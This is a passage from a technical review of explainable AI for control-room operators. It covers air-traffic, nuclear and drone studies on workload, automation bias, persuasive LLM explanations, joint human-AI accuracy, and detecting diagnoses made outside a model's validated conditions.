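The air-traffic study by Cartocci and colleagues does separate them, because both of its conditions included the same kind of advice. At a training school in Toulouse, 11 experienced controllers and 10 students near the end of their training looked at situations in which aircraft were on course to pass too close to each other. An algorithm searched many possible routes and proposed the best one it found. In one condition the screen showed only that solution, and in the other it also showed a heatmap of the routes the algorithm had tried, with safe areas in green and dangerous ones in red. From the heatmap, a controller could see that one aircraft might also turn left, or that another had to turn soon.

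Eight electrodes recorded each participant's brain activity. The workload measure was the strength of slow theta waves at the front of the head divided by that of alpha waves further back, a ratio that usually rises with mental effort. The ratio was significantly lower with the heatmap for both experts and students, though the effect was small. Participants were also more willing to use the version with the heatmap.

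An added explanation can therefore reduce workload, perhaps because the heatmap shows controllers what they would otherwise have to work out, such as why the aircraft shouldn't simply turn the other way. But the study didn't measure how quickly or accurately controllers made decisions. Without that performance data, a lower workload reading could mean either that the heatmap made the decisions easier or that controllers put less thought into them.

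In interviews, the experts were less enthusiastic than the brain recordings might suggest. They warned that the heatmap could clutter the display and hide critical information, and they preferred the plain solution. Participants thought the fuller explanation better suited to training and planning than to live traffic. The interviews and brain recordings are compatible, since the test presented one conflict at a time, while the experts were thinking of a busy sector.

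Abbas and colleagues describe an older nuclear experiment, from 2012, that also found a benefit. Hsieh and colleagues gave 32 graduate students a system that helped them identify the right procedure for an abnormal event. Errors and decision time each fell by 25%, and mental workload also fell. The system let users filter out irrelevant information and put critical alarms first, so they had less to read. Mietkiewicz and colleagues point out that Hsieh's team did not measure situation awareness, which suffered in the formaldehyde plant.

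### Displays proposed for nuclear control rooms

Nuclear engineers have thought carefully about how to present a diagnosis under time pressure, but two recent designs have not yet been tested with operators.

Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants*, base their display on how an operator notices that something is wrong, works out what it is, and then chooses a response. The screen always shows the most likely diagnosis and the time left before the reactor shuts down automatically, coloured by urgency. A table shows whether the conditions for starting the corresponding procedure are met. A diagram of the plant marks the systems that contributed most to the diagnosis in red, orange and yellow. Selecting any item brings up its readings and trends in a shared panel, so the operator does not have to change screens. Selecting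 the diagnosis reveals the alternatives and the model's confidence in each.

In *Concept of understandable diagnostic cause visualization with explainable AI*, Shin, Kang and colleagues cut the explanation down further. Their neural network reads 391 measurements from a simulated plant and recognises 15 abnormal events. The software traces each diagnosis back through the network to score each measurement's contribution, and keeps only the contributions that supported the diagnosis. A separate model of how mass and energy flow through the plant then lists the chains of equipment that the diagnosed event could affect. The software picks the chain with the highest total score and marks only its systems on a plant map.

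The result is much easier to take in than a heatmap with spots all over the plant. Both teams expect such displays to reduce the operator's mental workload but say they still need to test them with users.

### Fewer explanations and better places for them

Explaining each event instead of each alarm saves the most time. If the 40 alarms come from three events, three 15-second explanations take 45 seconds and leave the operator more than nine minutes to deal with the plant. For the cooling loop, one message could replace separate texts about the reactor temperature, the valve and whatever else follows: "Cooling water probably warm, or reactor thermometer drifting. Valve fully open in 30 minutes. Measure the inlet pipe." An operator can read these 18 words in about five seconds.

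The formaldehyde experiment offers some support for grouping, because the on-screen procedures were organised by alarm while the suggestion box addressed the fault as a whole. People with the box reacted much faster to the first two faults, but the box also gave them a diagnosis and an exact setting, so grouping can explain only part of the difference.

Grouping alarms by event is risky because it requires information about which alarms each event caused, and attributions don't provide that. Suppose 39 of the 40 alarms result from lost cooling and one comes from an unrelated gas leak. If the software puts the gas alarm in the cooling group because it occurred at the same time, the operator may never see it. Any alarm that the software can't confidently link to an event should therefore stay on its own line.

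Another way to limit explanation is to hide detail until the operator asks for it. In the air-traffic interviews, both experts and students thought that access on demand would be most useful in complex or busy situations. They know the work, but the experiment did not test their opinion. In the spacecraft experiments, deeper explanations helped most when the diagnosis was uncertain, which suggests that the software should offer more detail unprompted in those cases.

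Engineers can also match the display to the layout of the plant. An operator who knows where the cooling system is on the overview screen can find a red mark there faster than they can read a sensor's name and work out where it belongs. The missing overview at Milford Haven makes this a reasonable priority, but the evidence so far concerns only the model. Shin and colleagues arranged the network's inputs by their position in the plant, and found that removing the ten highest-scoring measurements then damaged the diagnosis somewhat more than it did with randomly ordered inputs. This suggests that the explanations became better at identifying what the network used, but it doesn't show that operators would diagnose a fault sooner. A map also can't mark a part of the plant that has no sensor, so in the cooling loop it would highlight the reactor and its valve but not the inlet pipe.

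### When hiding detail hides the grounds for doubt

All these ways of shortening an explanation leave out information that may be the reason to distrust the diagnosis. In the design by Shin and colleagues, when the network diagnosed a leaking steam generator tube, one of the three systems it had relied on most was the essential service water system. The flow model showed no physical path from the leak to that system, so the software removed the system from the display. The same thing happened when the network diagnosed a loss of vacuum in the condenser.

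Shin and colleagues count these removals as successes because the service water would have confused operators. Both diagnoses were correct, so the removals did no harm. But a network that relies on the same apparently unrelated system to diagnose two very different faults may have learned a quirk of the simulator, and the removals hide this from people who should know about it. Discarding contributions that counted against the diagnosis also hides useful information.

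The filter also does not check the network's diagnosis. It keeps only what the event named by the network could physically affect. If the network names the wrong event, the operator will still see a chain of equipment that makes physical sense for that event, so the filter makes the display more plausible without making the diagnosis more likely to be right.

Putting the missing detail behind a button only partly solves the problem, because the operator who most needs it is already overloaded with information and has no particular reason to press the button. In the design by Cho and Lee, a close second diagnosis appears only after the operator selects the first. If the odds are 7 to 3 in favor of warm water over a faulty thermometer, an operator who never selects the first diagnosis will not learn that the thermometer might be faulty.

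It is better to treat grounds for doubt differently from supporting detail. The software can hide a list of 16 contributing sensors with little harm, but it should always show a serious rival cause, a suspect instrument or a heavy reliance on something outside the expected path. Cho and Lee's screen does this for instruments by displaying the results of sensor checks only when a check has found a fault. Software could likewise show the second diagnosis whenever its probability passes some limit. If each warning takes five seconds to read, adding one to each of the three explanations raises the total from 45 seconds to 60, which is still a tenth of what 40 separate explanations would take. The full attribution can go into a log for the engineers who maintain the model, who have time to investigate why it repeatedly relies on service water data.

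If such a warning accompanied every diagnosis, operators would soon learn to ignore it, as they do with nuisance alarms. The designer has to set the threshold so that warnings are rare enough to be noticed, even though some weaker grounds for doubt will then stay hidden until the flood is over.

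## Explanations that make operators trust wrong answers

Operators usually treat a diagnosis as sound when the screen shows no warning. A good explanation should help them notice a wrong diagnosis, but an explanation can also make the error harder to notice, because people accept an answer more easily when it comes with reasons. In the architecture experiment, wrong reasons did some harm even though the advice was right. This section covers cases where the advice itself is wrong and the reasons make operators more likely to accept it.

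### Trust, reliance and automation bias

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) describes trust as the attitude that a system will help its users when the outcome is uncertain, and reliance as what people observably do with its advice. Operators' reliance can differ from their trust. An operator may follow a monitoring model they distrust because there is no time to check it, or praise a model and still double-check everything.

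Overtrust means relying on a system more than its accuracy in the situation warrants. Accepting one wrong answer doesn't prove overtrust, since even a careful operator will sometimes accept a mistake from a usually accurate model. Researchers therefore give people a mixture of right and wrong answers and count how often they accept each kind.

Studies of overtrust are older than most explainable AI. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of airliners with computerised cockpits. They defined automation bias as the errors people make when they use automated cues as a shortcut instead of looking for information themselves. These include omission errors, where a person misses a problem because the automation did not flag it, and commission errors, where a person follows a wrong recommendation without checking it or despite evidence against it.

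*Automation*, an early report for NASA by Skitka, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simulated aircraft, tracking a target with a joystick while they watched gauges and a map. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. These students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce 6 of 100 events, and students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other occasions, the aid recommended something that the gauges or map contradicted, and students followed the recommendation 3.92 times on average.

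The aid still helped overall, raising the number of correct responses from about 84 to 89 in 100. The students overtrusted it in their behaviour even though they underrated it in a questionnaire, where they guessed that about 82% of its recommendations were right. The true figure was 94%.

In later experiments, Skitka gave students written scenarios that stated what the gauges showed, what the computer recommended and how reliable each was. The preference for the computer disappeared. Skitka concludes that people make commission errors mainly because they stop checking the gauges, not because they read them and discount them. If so, an explanation could lead to more of these errors, because a list of supporting readings looks like the result of a check the operator has not made.

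Among 144 students, three obvious remedies did not reduce errors: adding a second crew member, telling students to verify every recommendation, and displaying the word "Verify" on the screen. Students who were taught about commission and omission errors made an average of 2.59 commission errors out of a possible six, compared with 3.84 for students given ordinary training, but the teaching had no effect on omission errors.

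### The accuracy of a person and a model together

Suppose the model is right in a share $p$ of cases, and the person accepts a share $a$ of its right answers. The error recovery $r$ is the share of its wrong answers that the person replaces with the right one.

If $p$ is 0.6, the model is right in 60 cases out of 100. The final answer is right in $60a$ of these, because anyone who rejects the only right answer ends up with a wrong one. In the other 40 cases the final answer is right only if the person recovers from the error, which happens $40r$ times. In general,

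$$\text{joint accuracy} = pa + (1-p)r.$$

Someone who accepts everything has $a = 1$ and $r = 0$, and so scores exactly $p$. To beat the model, a person needs

$$r > \frac{p(1-a)}{1-p}.$$

If a model is right 60% of the time ($p = 0.6$) and an operator accepts 90% of its right answers ($a = 0.9$), recovery, the share of wrong answers the operator corrects, has to exceed 15% for the operator to outperform the model. With $p = 0.95$ and the same $a$, recovery would have to exceed 190%, which is impossible. An operator who rejects one in ten of the more accurate model's right answers therefore can't outperform it, even by correcting every error.

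The formula also shows that an explanation can raise joint accuracy just by persuading operators to accept more answers. An explanation that raises acceptance of every answer by ten points, right or wrong, adds $0.1p$ and takes away at most $0.1(1-p)$, so joint accuracy rises whenever the model is right more than half the time. Suppose $p = 0.95$ and an operator moves from $a = 0.9$ and $r = 0.6$ to accepting everything. Joint accuracy rises from 88.5% to 95%, even though the operator now accepts every wrong diagnosis. This would look like a success in an experiment that reports only average accuracy, so experiments need to report $a$ and $r$ as well.

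### Visual puzzles and logic questions

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments that measured all of these quantities. The participants were university science and engineering students, and none were recruited as operators.

In the first experiment, explanations made people more confident but not more accurate. Twenty-seven students solved up to 16 visual puzzles, choosing the missing panel of a pattern. They answered alone, then saw an AI's answer, then saw an explanation, either a text or a heatmap, and could change their answer at each step. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Confidence, on a five-point scale, hardly changed after the AI's answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 after the explanation. This result combines texts and heatmaps,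 so it can't be attributed to text alone.

The second experiment gave ten hard puzzles to each of 100 students, in five groups of 20. The AI was right on six and wrong on four. The third experiment gave 80 other students ten logic questions from the American law-school admission test, and the AI was again right on six and wrong on four. The table lists the groups for which Cohen and colleagues give numerical values for both $a$ and $r$, with the joint accuracy calculated from the formula.

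| Task and support | Right answers accepted ($a$) | Error recovery ($r$) | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, text explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles, probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Logic, answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Logic, text by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Logic, text by human experts | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Logic, probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

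For the puzzles with text, the calculation is $0.6 \times 0.842 + 0.4 \times 0.162 = 0.570$. Showing probabilities for each possible answer more than doubled error recovery, which added 8.5 points, but people also accepted fewer right answers, which subtracted 5. The net gain of 3.5 points was not significant. Recovery did not differ significantly across the four groups with AI either, though it came close (p = .055). The contrast is suggestive, and with only 20 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a real difference.

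The ranking was quite different on the logic questions. Students given text explanations by a language model had the highest acceptance of right answers and the highest recovery, and they were significantly more accurate than every other group. They were the only group to beat the AI's own accuracy of 60%, but they still failed to correct more than half of its errors.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that a written explanation suits a verbal problem better than a visual one, because the reader can compare it directly with the argument in the question. That fits the idea that explanations help when they make an answer easy to check. The prompt may also have mattered, because it asked the language model to comment on each of the four options, so readers could compare the chosen answer with the other three. However, the two experiments differed in their tasks, AI models, explanations and probabilities,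 so they can't show which difference was responsible.

### Arguments for wrong answers

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations written to be more or less persuasive. The 320 participants, recruited online, each made 20 judgements about either a person's income or whether a student would pass a class. One group saw only a prediction by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The others also saw a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. After each judgement, all participants learned whether they had been right.

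Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with none, but extremely persuasive explanations seemed to put some of them off. An exploratory analysis suggests that the extra reliance did not improve accuracy because much of it was on wrong predictions. People also took longest to respond after the extremely persuasive texts, even though timing started only once the whole text was on the screen. In a control room, such texts would slow operators down without making their decisions more accurate.

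In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), participants judged answers to questions they could rarely solve themselves. The participants were high-school graduates recruited online, 25 in each of five groups, and the questions came from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person saw eight answers by the language model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and judged whether each was correct.

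| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Wrong answers among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| The model's full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

One-sided arguments raised acceptance of right answers by almost 14 points and of wrong ones by almost 4. Arguments on both sides raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones.

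Palod and colleagues call the last column "false trust" and write that one-sided explanations and reasoning traces increased it compared with showing the answer alone, but their own figures show it was highest when people saw no explanation. The measure falls when people accept many more right answers, even if they also accept more wrong ones, so the middle column is a better guide to whether people catch errors. The differences in that column are small, each percentage rests on about 100 judgements, and the main results include no significance tests.

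Participants said that the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the written reasoning. Yet a different language model had written the argument afterwards, with no access to how the first model had reached its answer.

### Intrusion alerts on drones

*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) is the closest of these studies to plant monitoring. They trained a model to detect cyberattacks on drones from network traffic and flight data, then asked 57 people to audit 20 of its alerts after the event. The model was right on 14 and wrong on 6. Its stated confidence was deliberately uninformative, so people couldn't use it as a guide.

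Nguyen and colleagues compared three groups. One saw only the model's verdict. Another had a dashboard with SHAP values, counterfactuals and a tool for testing changed inputs. The third could ask a language model about the same evidence in a chat. The researchers recorded each person's judgement before and after using the interface. Self-reliance in the table is how often people who started with the right answer kept it when the advice was wrong.

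| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Self-reliance | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Final accuracy | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Both interfaces raised accuracy, but a user who accepted every verdict from the model would have scored 70%, and chat users did almost no better. They also abandoned nearly all their correct answers when the model disagreed. They still rated the chat slightly more useful than the dashboard. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a fluent reply makes people less inclined to inspect the raw data. The study tested only for differences across all three groups, so the difference between the chat and the dashboard is less certain than the difference between having explanations and having none.

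The paper calls its participants operators, but it required them to have experience with AI or machine learning, not with drones or network security. This is a common weakness. Of the 22 experiments on appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or online crowd workers.

### Does training protect people?

Studies of professionals are only somewhat reassuring. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) reviews the evidence for nuclear regulators. It describes research in which some airline pilots shut down an engine in a simulator because of a false automated alert, although they had said beforehand that they would not.

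*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, which built up confidence in the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly and inexperienced ones 79.7%. When it was wrong, those figures fell to 45.5% and 19.8%, so even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of these mammograms wrong.

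Stein also reports an experiment, published in 2023, in which systematically biased AI advice lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. With explanations added, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the improvement was not significant.

A more accurate model will not necessarily solve the problem. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* notes that highly accurate automation is known to increase automation bias, which makes people less able to detect the remaining errors. An operator who has checked 200 diagnoses in a row and found them all correct is likely to see further checking as a waste of time.

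### Rejecting a correct alarm

An operator can also reject a correct answer. In the cooling loop, this would mean deciding that the reactor thermometer has drifted when the incoming water really is warm. Researchers study this error less often. Raees and Papangelis found 13 studies that measured over-reliance and 8 that measured under-reliance.

In the experiments, students who saw only the AI's answers to the logic questions rejected 37.5% of the correct ones, and those who saw probabilities rejected 45%. The language model's explanations cut this to about 11%. In a control room, an explanation that persuades an operator to take a real alarm seriously could be very valuable.

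A faithful but odd explanation, such as "maintenance flag 80%", can also cause the error by leading operators to doubt a real alarm. A history of false alarms has the same effect. When only one alarm in 20 is real, an operator who dismisses them all is right 95% of the time but misses every real event. In the formula, $p$ is 0.05, $a$ is 0 and $r$ is 1.

The formula weights both errors equally, but their costs differ. If a check costs £200 and would prevent a £100,000 loss when the alarm is real, it is worth making whenever the chance of a real alarm exceeds 1 in 500. An operator on a quiet shift should therefore rarely dismiss a serious alarm based on an explanation alone. In an alarm flood, checking one alarm takes time from others, so the chance that it is real must be higher to justify the check.

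People seem to lean towards action when the stakes are high. Skitka asked 61 students to imagine supervising a nuclear plant where either the computer or the gauges indicated that a shutdown was needed and the other source showed nothing wrong. The students tended to follow whichever source indicated a shutdown, especially if waiting might release radioactivity. But they had no history of false alarms to make them sceptical, and shutting down an imaginary plant had no real consequences.

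*Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes showing supporting explanations only when a user's trust is low, to keep users from rejecting good advice without encouraging those who already trust the system too much. This assumes the low trust is a mistake. An operator may distrust a diagnosis because the plant is behaving in a way the model was not trained on, and a supporting explanation should not talk them out of that doubt.

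### Deciding before seeing the advice

One remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and two other designs meant to keep people from accepting the AI's advice too quickly: a 30-second wait, and a button that people had to press to see the advice. In an online experiment, 199 people looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce the carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave advice that was right three times in four. The table shows how often people chose the correct ingredient to remove.

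| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with a forcing design |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals on which the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The forcing designs more than tripled error recovery, although people would still have done much better on those meals without any AI. Average accuracy did not change significantly, apparently because the designs also made people reject more of the AI's right answers. With $p = 0.75$ in the formula, the averages imply that people accepted about 72% of the right answers with a plain explanation and 67% with a forcing design.

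People also rated the forcing designs as more complex, and those who liked an interface more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues did not report decision times, but if an operator needs 20 minutes to diagnose an alarm without the AI, deciding first uses up the time the AI was meant to save. Stein recommends the method for reviews of safety documents, which take months, and only for findings that matter to safety. A lighter version for alarm screens might have the operator choose "process", "instrument" or "not sure" before the diagnosis appears.

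Recording a judgement first does not guarantee that people will keep it. Participants in the drone study recorded one before using the interface, and chat users still abandoned most of their right answers when the model was wrong. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI advice on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

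### Showing evidence against the answer

The exam experiment by Palod and colleagues is the best evidence for presenting both sides. People shown arguments for and against an answer accepted 46.9% of wrong answers, compared with 58.0% for people shown a one-sided argument. They also accepted fewer right answers (67.7% instead of 74.0%) and found the arguments helpful less often (in 72.4% of cases instead of 83.0%).

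Reading two arguments takes longer than reading one, and operators in an alarm flood have less time to spare than people taking an exam. A control-room display could limit the counter-evidence to the reading that fits the diagnosis worst. If the model reports a sticking valve, for example, the display might show "Against: valve has followed every command in the past hour". An operator can read this in a few seconds and check it on the valve's trend plot.

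The counter-evidence has to come from the plant data, because a language model asked for objections may invent them, which could lead operators to reject more correct alarms. Skitka's scenarios suggest a simpler measure, displaying the independent gauges as prominently as the diagnosis. Students who saw both presented equally did not favour the computer, although they also had exact reliability figures, which an operator would seldom have.

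### Showing probabilities

A probability takes almost no time to read. It worked well on the visual puzzles, where students also rated it the clearest form of support. It did not improve accuracy on the logic questions, because the language model often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, so nobody could use them to spot errors. Raees and Papangelis list displaying uncertainty among the measures that had no effect on appropriate reliance.

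A probability is useful if it is calibrated, meaning that of the diagnoses marked 70%, about seven in ten are right. Neither set of probabilities in the experiments by Cohen and colleagues had been corrected for calibration. Uncorrected probabilities can still carry information that people fail to use. For the puzzles, Cohen and colleagues calculated how accurate the answers would have been if software had taken the AI's answer whenever its top probability led the next by more than ten points, and the student's answer otherwise. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with the 60.5% that the same students achieved when they weighed the probabilities themselves.

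Applied to alarms, this rule would reserve the operator's judgement for cases where the model gives its two leading causes similar probabilities. The system could also use the gap between those probabilities to decide when to ask for a prior judgement or show counter-evidence, so that these slower remedies are not used on every alarm. But the operator would not review errors the model makes with high confidence. In the puzzles, the rule would have lowered error recovery from 37.5% to 31.2%. It would be most dangerous in conditions unlike the training data, where a model can assign a high probability to a wrong answer.

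## Explanations outside the conditions the model was tested in

Even a well-calibrated probability applies only to the conditions in which engineers checked it, called the model's validated domain. This domain may be narrower than the training data, since a supplier can train a model on five years of records but test it only on steady production.

A plant can move outside the conditions its model was tested in for many reasons. During start-up and shutdown, a reactor passes through temperatures at which it never normally runs. A new feedstock changes how much heat the reaction gives off, and ageing equipment transfers that heat less well each year. A failed sensor can produce a combination of readings that no real plant state would. The plant may also develop a type of fault that is absent from the training records. *Technical Basis for Advanced Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning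 Adoption* (Agarwal, Walker and colleagues, 2022) shows a pump-motor temperature at a nuclear plant rising in summer and falling in winter, so summer readings would be outside the range of a model tested only on winter data. In *Robust Abnormality Diagnosis Model Considering Nuclear Power Plants Data Trends*, Cho and Lee raise the risk that a model trained on a simulator may be outside its tested conditions from its first day in a real plant.

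Models also make mistakes inside their domain, but there the error rate is known. If a diagnostic model got 95 of 100 test cases right, its operators can expect about one wrong diagnosis in twenty and plan for it. Outside the domain, the test result doesn't predict how often the model will be wrong. It may do just as well or fail completely. *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (Park, Awadalla and colleagues, 2021) tested existing medical models on similar data from other sources. A skin-lesion model's accuracy fell from 92% to 74%, and a lung-sound model's accuracy fell from 78.5% to 2.1% on recordings from a different stethoscope.

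### Shares that always add up

An attribution gives no warning of any of this. Suppose the cooling-loop model learned only from normal production, and the reactor is now starting up at 30 °C with the cooling valve shut. The network has to output something, and with no training data nearby, its scores are accidents:

| Reactor temperature | Valve opening | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 80 °C | 40% | 0.10 |
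| 30 °C | 40% | 0.70 |
| 80 °C | 0% | 0.20 |
| 30 °C | 0% | 0.95 |

Revealing the temperature first adds 0.60, and the valve then adds 0.25. In the other order, the valve adds 0.10 and the temperature adds 0.75. The Shapley values are the averages over the two orders, 0.675 for the temperature and 0.175 for the valve, and they add up to 0.85, the score minus the baseline. The screen shows "reactor temperature 79%, valve opening 21%", which looks as complete as the "56%, 44%" that explained a real cooling problem.

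This happens for any input. In each order, every step starts from the output where the previous step ended, so the steps add up to the total change in the score. Averaging over the orders preserves that total. The sum would be correct even if the network's outputs were arbitrary, as long as it always gave the same output for the same input.

A classifier's probabilities have the same defect, because they add up to 100% over the faults it was trained to recognize, whether or not any of them has occurred. The skin-lesion model that Park and colleagues tested classified every photograph of a face as a vascular lesion. *A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis* (2026) points out that scores calculated from a classifier's own output can't easily be used to detect a confident mistake. A language-model explainer that receives only the label and the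 probabilities has no better information for detecting one.

Verifying the explanation separately doesn't help much. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) reports that its guarantees for predictions and explanations could not replace each other. The prediction guarantee failed when the data drifted, and the explanation guarantee failed when data were scarce or engineers had compressed the model.

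During start-up, an operator would probably dismiss an alarm about a cold reactor. A new feedstock is more dangerous because each reading may look ordinary.

### Measuring how familiar a reading is

Novelty detection compares current readings with the training data to find conditions the model was not trained on. The simplest version checks whether each sensor's reading is within its usual range, so it misses unusual combinations of individually normal readings.

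Take the opening of the cooling valve and the flow of water through it. Standardise both, so that 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it, and suppose that their correlation in the training data is 0.95. The squared Mahalanobis distance measures how far a pair of readings $(x_1, x_2)$ is from the average, allowing for the correlation $\rho$:

$$D^2 = \frac{x_1^2 - 2\rho x_1 x_2 + x_2^2}{1-\rho^2}.$$

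For the reading (2, 2), the valve is unusually far open and the flow is unusually high, as one would expect. The squared distance $D^2$ is $(4 - 7.6 + 4)/0.0975$, or about 4.1. For (2, −2), the valve is just as far open but the flow is unusually low, and $D^2$ is $(4 + 7.6 + 4)/0.0975 = 160$. Each sensor is within two standard deviations of its average in both cases. If normal readings follow a bell-shaped distribution, a share $e^{-D^2/2}$ of them is at least this far out, which is about 13% for the first pair and practically none for the second.

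The squared prediction error used in contribution plots would also catch (2, −2). But it would be zero for (8, 8), which fits the usual relationship perfectly even though the plant has never run nearly that hard. The Mahalanobis distance for (8, 8) is about 66, so this check catches it too.

Small changes are much harder to detect than large ones. Park and colleagues applied a Mahalanobis check to the internal features of their medical models, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar data. For the skin model, the check rejected all the faces and 99.8% of a set of everyday pictures, but only 10% of the skin images from a similar collection. It rejected 46% of the recordings from the different stethoscope, so more than half would have passed as familiar, even though the model classified almost none of them correctly. A new feedstock is probably a small change, like the different stethoscope,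 and would therefore be hard to detect.

No check can detect a change that leaves its inputs unchanged. For example, if a new feedstock alters the reaction but the controller keeps every measured temperature and flow in its usual pattern, the measured distance from the tested conditions stays small.

### Every fault is unusual

Every detectable fault is a departure from normal operation, so a novelty check trained on normal data will reject the readings from a fault just when the operator wants a diagnosis.

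*Demonstration and Evaluation of Explainable and Trustworthy Predictive Technology for Condition-based Maintenance* (Walker, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes VIPER, an Idaho National Laboratory program that diagnoses faults in the circulating water systems of nuclear plants. VIPER includes autoencoders trained only on healthy data, which should flag abnormal readings. These include readings caused by waterbox fouling, a build-up of debris that the diagnostic models also cover as a fault. The flag is useful as an alarm, but the operator cannot tell from it whether to believe the diagnosis.

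For that, the software has to compare the readings with past examples of the diagnosed fault as well as with normal running. Suppose the training data include readings from a partly blocked pipe that centre on (2, −2), and each sensor varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Valve, flow | $D^2$ from normal | $D^2$ from blocked pipe | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 4.1 | 64 | Normal running, high cooling demand |
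| (2, −2) | 160 | 0 | Blocked pipe |
| (−2, 2) | 160 | 128 | Neither |

The last two readings are equally far from normal, but only one resembles a known fault. A classifier with only two classes, normal and blocked pipe, would have to assign the third reading to one of them, and an attribution method would produce an explanation for either label.

The valve in the third case is nearly shut while the flow meter shows a high flow. Either water is leaking through the valve, which would be a new fault, or the meter has failed. These two readings can't distinguish the explanations, but a third sensor may. If the flow is really high, the water should leave the jacket cooler than usual for that valve position. If the outlet temperature is instead normal for that position, and replacing the meter's reading with the expected flow makes all the readings consistent, the meter has probably failed. If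 no single correction makes the readings consistent, a new process fault becomes more likely, although several sensors may have failed together. The method is also limited because a slow sensor drift can look exactly like a real change, as Klymenko proved for thermometers.

### How often software recognises a new fault

*Open-Set Fault Diagnosis in Multimode Processes via Fine-Grained Deep Feature Representation* (Li, Atoui and Li, 2025) tested this kind of comparison on the Tennessee Eastman process. Li and colleagues trained a network on normal operation and 12 faults, then added a fault it had never seen. Each test used two operating modes, which differed in product mix or production rate. The same fault looks different in each mode, so an average over both would describe neither. The researchers therefore grouped each fault's examples into one cluster per mode. They measured the Mahalanobis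 distance from a new case to the nearest cluster of the diagnosed fault, and rejected the diagnosis if that distance was extreme compared with the largest distances in training.

They compared their method with six standard ones, the simplest of which rejects a diagnosis when the classifier's highest probability is too low. The table shows accuracy averaged over six pairs of operating modes. A case counts as correct if the software names a known state correctly or recognises the new fault as unknown.

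| Fault left out of training | Highest probability | Distance to clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of a feed | 93.8% | 98.0% |
| Varying temperature of condenser cooling water | 83.0% | 98.3% |
| A fault of undisclosed cause | 71.8% | 97.8% |

Losing a feed disturbs the plant severely, which may be why even the simple method did well on that fault. On average, each of the six standard methods accepted more than half of the new-fault cases as known states, while the new method accepted 1.28%. All seven methods wrongly rejected only 1% to 2% of known cases, so a low rate of false warnings is weak evidence that a method can recognise new faults.

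The method also did well on a real test rig, averaging 99.7% accuracy, but one of the standard methods scored 99.5%. The rig had only three states: normal running and two blockages, each of which served in turn as the new fault.

These results don't cover every condition outside the model's domain. The test data came from the same operating modes as the training data, so the experiments did not include a start-up or a new feedstock. If a plant changed to a third mode, its known faults might well be rejected as new.

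Even very low error rates can produce many false warnings when new faults are rare. Suppose that 50 of 10,000 diagnoses concern a new fault. At the rates Li and colleagues report, their method would flag 49 of those 50. It would also wrongly reject 1.12% of the 9,950 known cases, adding 111 false flags, so only about three flags in ten would be right. A flag would still be a far better reason to investigate than the initial 1 in 200 chance of a new fault, but operators who expect every flag to mean a new fault will soon find that most do not.

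### Trustworthiness signals for nuclear operators

Nuclear engineers have tried using a model's explanation to warn of an unreliable diagnosis. In *An Approach to Establishing Operator Trust Through an Explainable Diagnostic Model*, Shin and Lee propose a two-step method. A neural network diagnoses the abnormal event, then a second model uses the explanation to assess whether the diagnosis is trustworthy. The operator sees this assessment and can disagree with it.

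*Ensuring Trustable Results through Misdiagnosis Detection with Explainable AI* (2024) tests whether a second model can detect a network's wrong diagnoses from their explanations, using 15 abnormal events from a reactor simulator. Shin and Lee assumed that a correct diagnosis of a given event relies on much the same measurements each time and that a wrong one does not. To give the second model examples of bad explanations, they labelled the explanation for the network's second-best diagnosis as wrong. They added more noise to the test data than to the training data to provoke errors.

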